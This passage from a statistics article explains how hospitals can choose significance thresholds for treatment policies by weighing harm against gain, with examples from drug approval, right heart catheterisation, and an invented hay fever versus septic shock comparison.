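If the distrust is about confounding, a hospital should add that doubt to the posterior and use α only to set how heavily it weighs harm, because a strict α can't detect hidden differences between patients. Suppose the estimated gain is 3 survivors per hundred, with a standard deviation of 2 from sampling error, which gives a null probability of 0.07. If doctors think these differences could add an error with a standard deviation of 3, the total standard deviation is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 and the null probability rises to 0.20. With 100 times as many patients, it would still be 0.16.

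The third reply is that changing practice has drawbacks, such as retraining staff and mistakes while they learn. These should also be counted separately from α. If they are as bad as losing half a survivor per hundred patients, the hospital can subtract 0.5 from the estimated gain. Using a strict α to account for them instead would block many worthwhile changes when records are scarce, and would allow changes too small to be worth the trouble when records are plentiful.

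### Levels that depend on the severity of the disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be for different diseases. The usual one-sided significance level is 2.5%, but they calculated that the best level is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), with the same main title, gives figures for 25 diseases. The harm of approving a useless drug is its side effects, which they set at 0.07 per patient for every disease, on a scale where death is 1. The harm of rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease:

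severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the disease).

They assume the drug is equally likely to be effective or useless, then find the trial size and significance level with the lowest expected cost.

| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Equivalent null probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 0.91 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 0.88 |
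| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 0.63 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.42 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.42 |

The last column applies the formula G/(G + H) to the same costs. A user of ESRL can't use the significance levels as values of α, because the two measure different things. The prostate cancer trial has 2,414 patients in each group, enough for an effective drug to score 4.3 standard errors on average. A drug that only just passes the 1.2% level scores 2.25, which is about halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and an effective one, so the evidence for each is nearly even despite the strict level.

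The model's thresholds for new drugs are probably too loose, because it counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, and few drugs remove the whole burden. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of it, the maximum allowed null probability would fall from 0.91 to 0.50 for pancreatic cancer and from 0.42 to 0.07 for prostate cancer. Pancreatic cancer, the more severe disease, would still have the looser threshold, but the values depend heavily on the benefit the user assumes.

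### Patients whom a good treatment harms

So far, "harm" has meant that a treatment is worse on average. But a treatment that is better on average can kill some patients who would have lived without it. In 2022, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang proposed counting these deaths separately, giving one weight to patients the treatment saves and another to patients it harms.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Suppose 70% of patients survive under usual care and 80% under a new treatment. The new treatment might save 10 in every hundred patients and harm nobody, or it might save 30 and kill 20. Both possibilities fit the same records, however many patients there are. If each death the treatment causes counts twice as much as each life it saves, the net benefit per hundred patients is +10 in the first case and −10 in the second.

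One cautious approach is to assume the most harm consistent with the records. The new treatment then passes only if a death caused counts at most 1.5 times as much as a life saved. If a death caused counted 19 times as much, the treatment would have to save more than 98% of patients to pass. A user should therefore never apply the ratio implied by α to this kind of harm.

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* uses records on right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart to measure pressures. The weight on helping a patient was fixed at 1, and the weight on harming one varied from 0.65 to 1.2. According to the paper's supplement, the estimated death rate ranged from roughly 29% to 33%, and the largest possible share of patients harmed from roughly 2% to 6%, so even small changes in the weight can matter. The supplement also restates the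 problem as helping as many patients as possible while keeping the share harmed below a limit, which doctors may find easier to specify than a weight.

### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest the following steps.

1. Name the harm and who bears it. "A fall that breaks a bone" is more useful than "a lower reward".
2. Choose the threshold that addresses it: α for doubt about a treatment's effect, δ for the whole policy, q for bad luck among patients, or N∧ for patients whom the records barely cover. If the records measure the harm directly, conformal calibration can turn a harm limit into a setting.
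3. Ask clinicians and patients for the ratio or the harm limit before they see any results.
4. Train policies at several values around the one they chose, and compare the policies on separate records.
5. Check how each policy treats different groups of patients, and look closely at the largest departures.
6. Fix the value, then test the policy once on a third set of records.
7. Review the choice as data accumulate.

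A concrete question helps with the third step: "If we switch 100 patients, and each either gains this much or loses that much, how many losses would you accept?" An answer of 10 means α = 0.1. Patients and officials may well disagree. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention that public meetings held by the US Food and Drug Administration revealed differences between its view of risks and benefits and patients' views. If the answers give values of α from 0.1 to 0.3 and the policy is the same throughout that range, nobody has to settle the disagreement.

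In the fifth step, some groups will look worse off by chance, just as some bad candidates pass when a hospital tests several. The hospital should list the groups in advance, and a bad result for one is a reason for doctors to read those patients' records. The largest departures are the biggest changes in dose and the changes that affect the most patients. Reading the records behind them would have shown that the sepsis recommendation rested on six patients.

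### Why the same records can't choose the threshold

The threshold no longer provides the protection it was meant to if an analyst skips most of these steps, trains a policy at each value of α, and keeps the one with the highest off-policy estimate computed from the training records.

Suppose every alternative to the doctors' choice would truly result in 1 fewer survivor per hundred patients, and the estimates have a standard error of 5. The policy departs from the doctors' choice wherever a one-sided test on the raw estimate is significant at level α. Gains are in survivors per hundred patients, averaged over all decisions.

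| α | Share of decisions changed | Apparent gain on the same records | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | +1.53 | −0.42 |
| 0.1 | 7% | +0.60 | −0.07 |
| 0.05 | 3% | +0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | +0.08 | −0.01 |

The loosest threshold has the highest estimated value but does the most harm. Its estimate would be the highest whatever the true gains were, because raising α towards 0.5 adds only departures with a positive estimated gain. Choosing α to maximize estimated value therefore always gives 0.5, which is the same as using no threshold. In the ECMO study, the policy without a threshold also had the highest estimated value.

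On separate records, the estimates would be right on average, and the strictest threshold would tend to look best. But the highest of several noisy estimates still tends to be too high by chance, so the final test needs a third set of records. If the hospital has too few patients for three sets, it can compare lower confidence bounds that allow for the number of policies tried, as some of the methods described earlier do.

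Even with separate records, picking the threshold with the highest average value ignores the ratio that clinicians and patients chose. It counts a unit of harm the same as a unit of gain, so the user unintentionally sets the weight to 1.

### A mild condition and a life-threatening one

The following figures are invented. The proposed change is a stronger tablet for hay fever, and a second drug to raise blood pressure for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Both drugs have side effects whether or not they work.

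| | Hay fever | Septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the drug works | 10 more days without symptoms | 5 more survivors per hundred |
| Side effects | drowsiness, which patients rate as bad as 9 days of symptoms | 2 deaths per hundred |
| Net gain G if it works | 1 day | 3 survivors per hundred |
| Harm H if it doesn't | 9 days | 2 deaths per hundred |
| α = G/(G + H) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| α if harm counts double | 0.05 | 0.43 |

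Suppose the null probability is 0.15 in both cases, and clinicians and patients agree that harm should count double. The hospital should keep the old tablet for hay fever, because patients who switched would lose half a day each on average, even without the extra weight on harm. For septic shock it should add the second drug, which would save about 2.3 more patients per hundred on average. With the conventional α of 0.05, the hospital would keep the old treatment in both cases.

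A hospital can reasonably accept weaker evidence for changing its treatment of shock than for changing its treatment of hay fever. Patients in shock can die if the hospital wrongly switches treatments, but they can also die if it wrongly keeps the old one, whereas a hay fever patient loses little by waiting.

The two conditions also need different second thresholds. Drowsiness may occasionally cause a serious accident, so the hospital could add a harm limit of one accident per thousand hay fever patients. This limit requires 999 calibration cases, which is realistic for such a common condition. For septic shock, a count threshold could rule out doses that doctors have hardly ever used.

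Next, the hospital trains several policies for septic shock. It then compares the gain each posterior predicts, in survivors per hundred patients, with the gain on separate records.

| α | Decisions changed | Predicted gain | Gain on separate records (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 1.1 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |
| 0.43 | 20% | 1.8 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |

The predictions hold up at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2. At 0.43 the prediction is too high by more than two standard errors, so the posterior is probably too optimistic about the less certain departures. The hospital should look for the cause, such as a prior that is too favorable to rare doses, and use 0.2 until it finds it. The second drug still passes at 0.2.

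Suppose the subgroup check then suggests that patients with heart disease do worse on the second drug. Doctors read those patients' records and find several cases of irregular heartbeat, a known side effect. They keep the old treatment for this group, fix α at 0.2 for everyone else, and run the final test.

The hospital should also plan for an unclear result. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies a decision-maker who can pay to collect more evidence before deciding, and who may give harm extra weight. The best rule starts with two cut-offs. The decision-maker adopts the new policy if the result is above the upper one, rejects it if the result is below the lower one, and collects more data if it falls in between. With the extra data, the decision-maker then uses a single cut-off to adopt or reject the policy. For septic shock, collecting more data could mean running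 a small randomised trial of the second drug.

More records alone are no reason to alter the ratio, because they change the null probabilities but not how bad a death is. A change in the stakes is a reason to alter it. For example, if better heart monitoring halved the deaths from side effects, G would rise to 4 and H would fall to 1, and with harm counted double, the ratio would give α = 0.67. The hospital could also return to a looser α once it has corrected the posterior and the predictions match new records.

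Repeating the final test each time new records arrive makes false positives more likely. A two-sided test at 5%, run five times as the data build up, gives at least one false positive about 14% of the time. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how many times to test, and adjust the test to match. Once every eligible patient gets the second drug, new records can't show how such patients would do without it, so a hospital that still has doubts would need to keep randomly assigning some patients to the old treatment.
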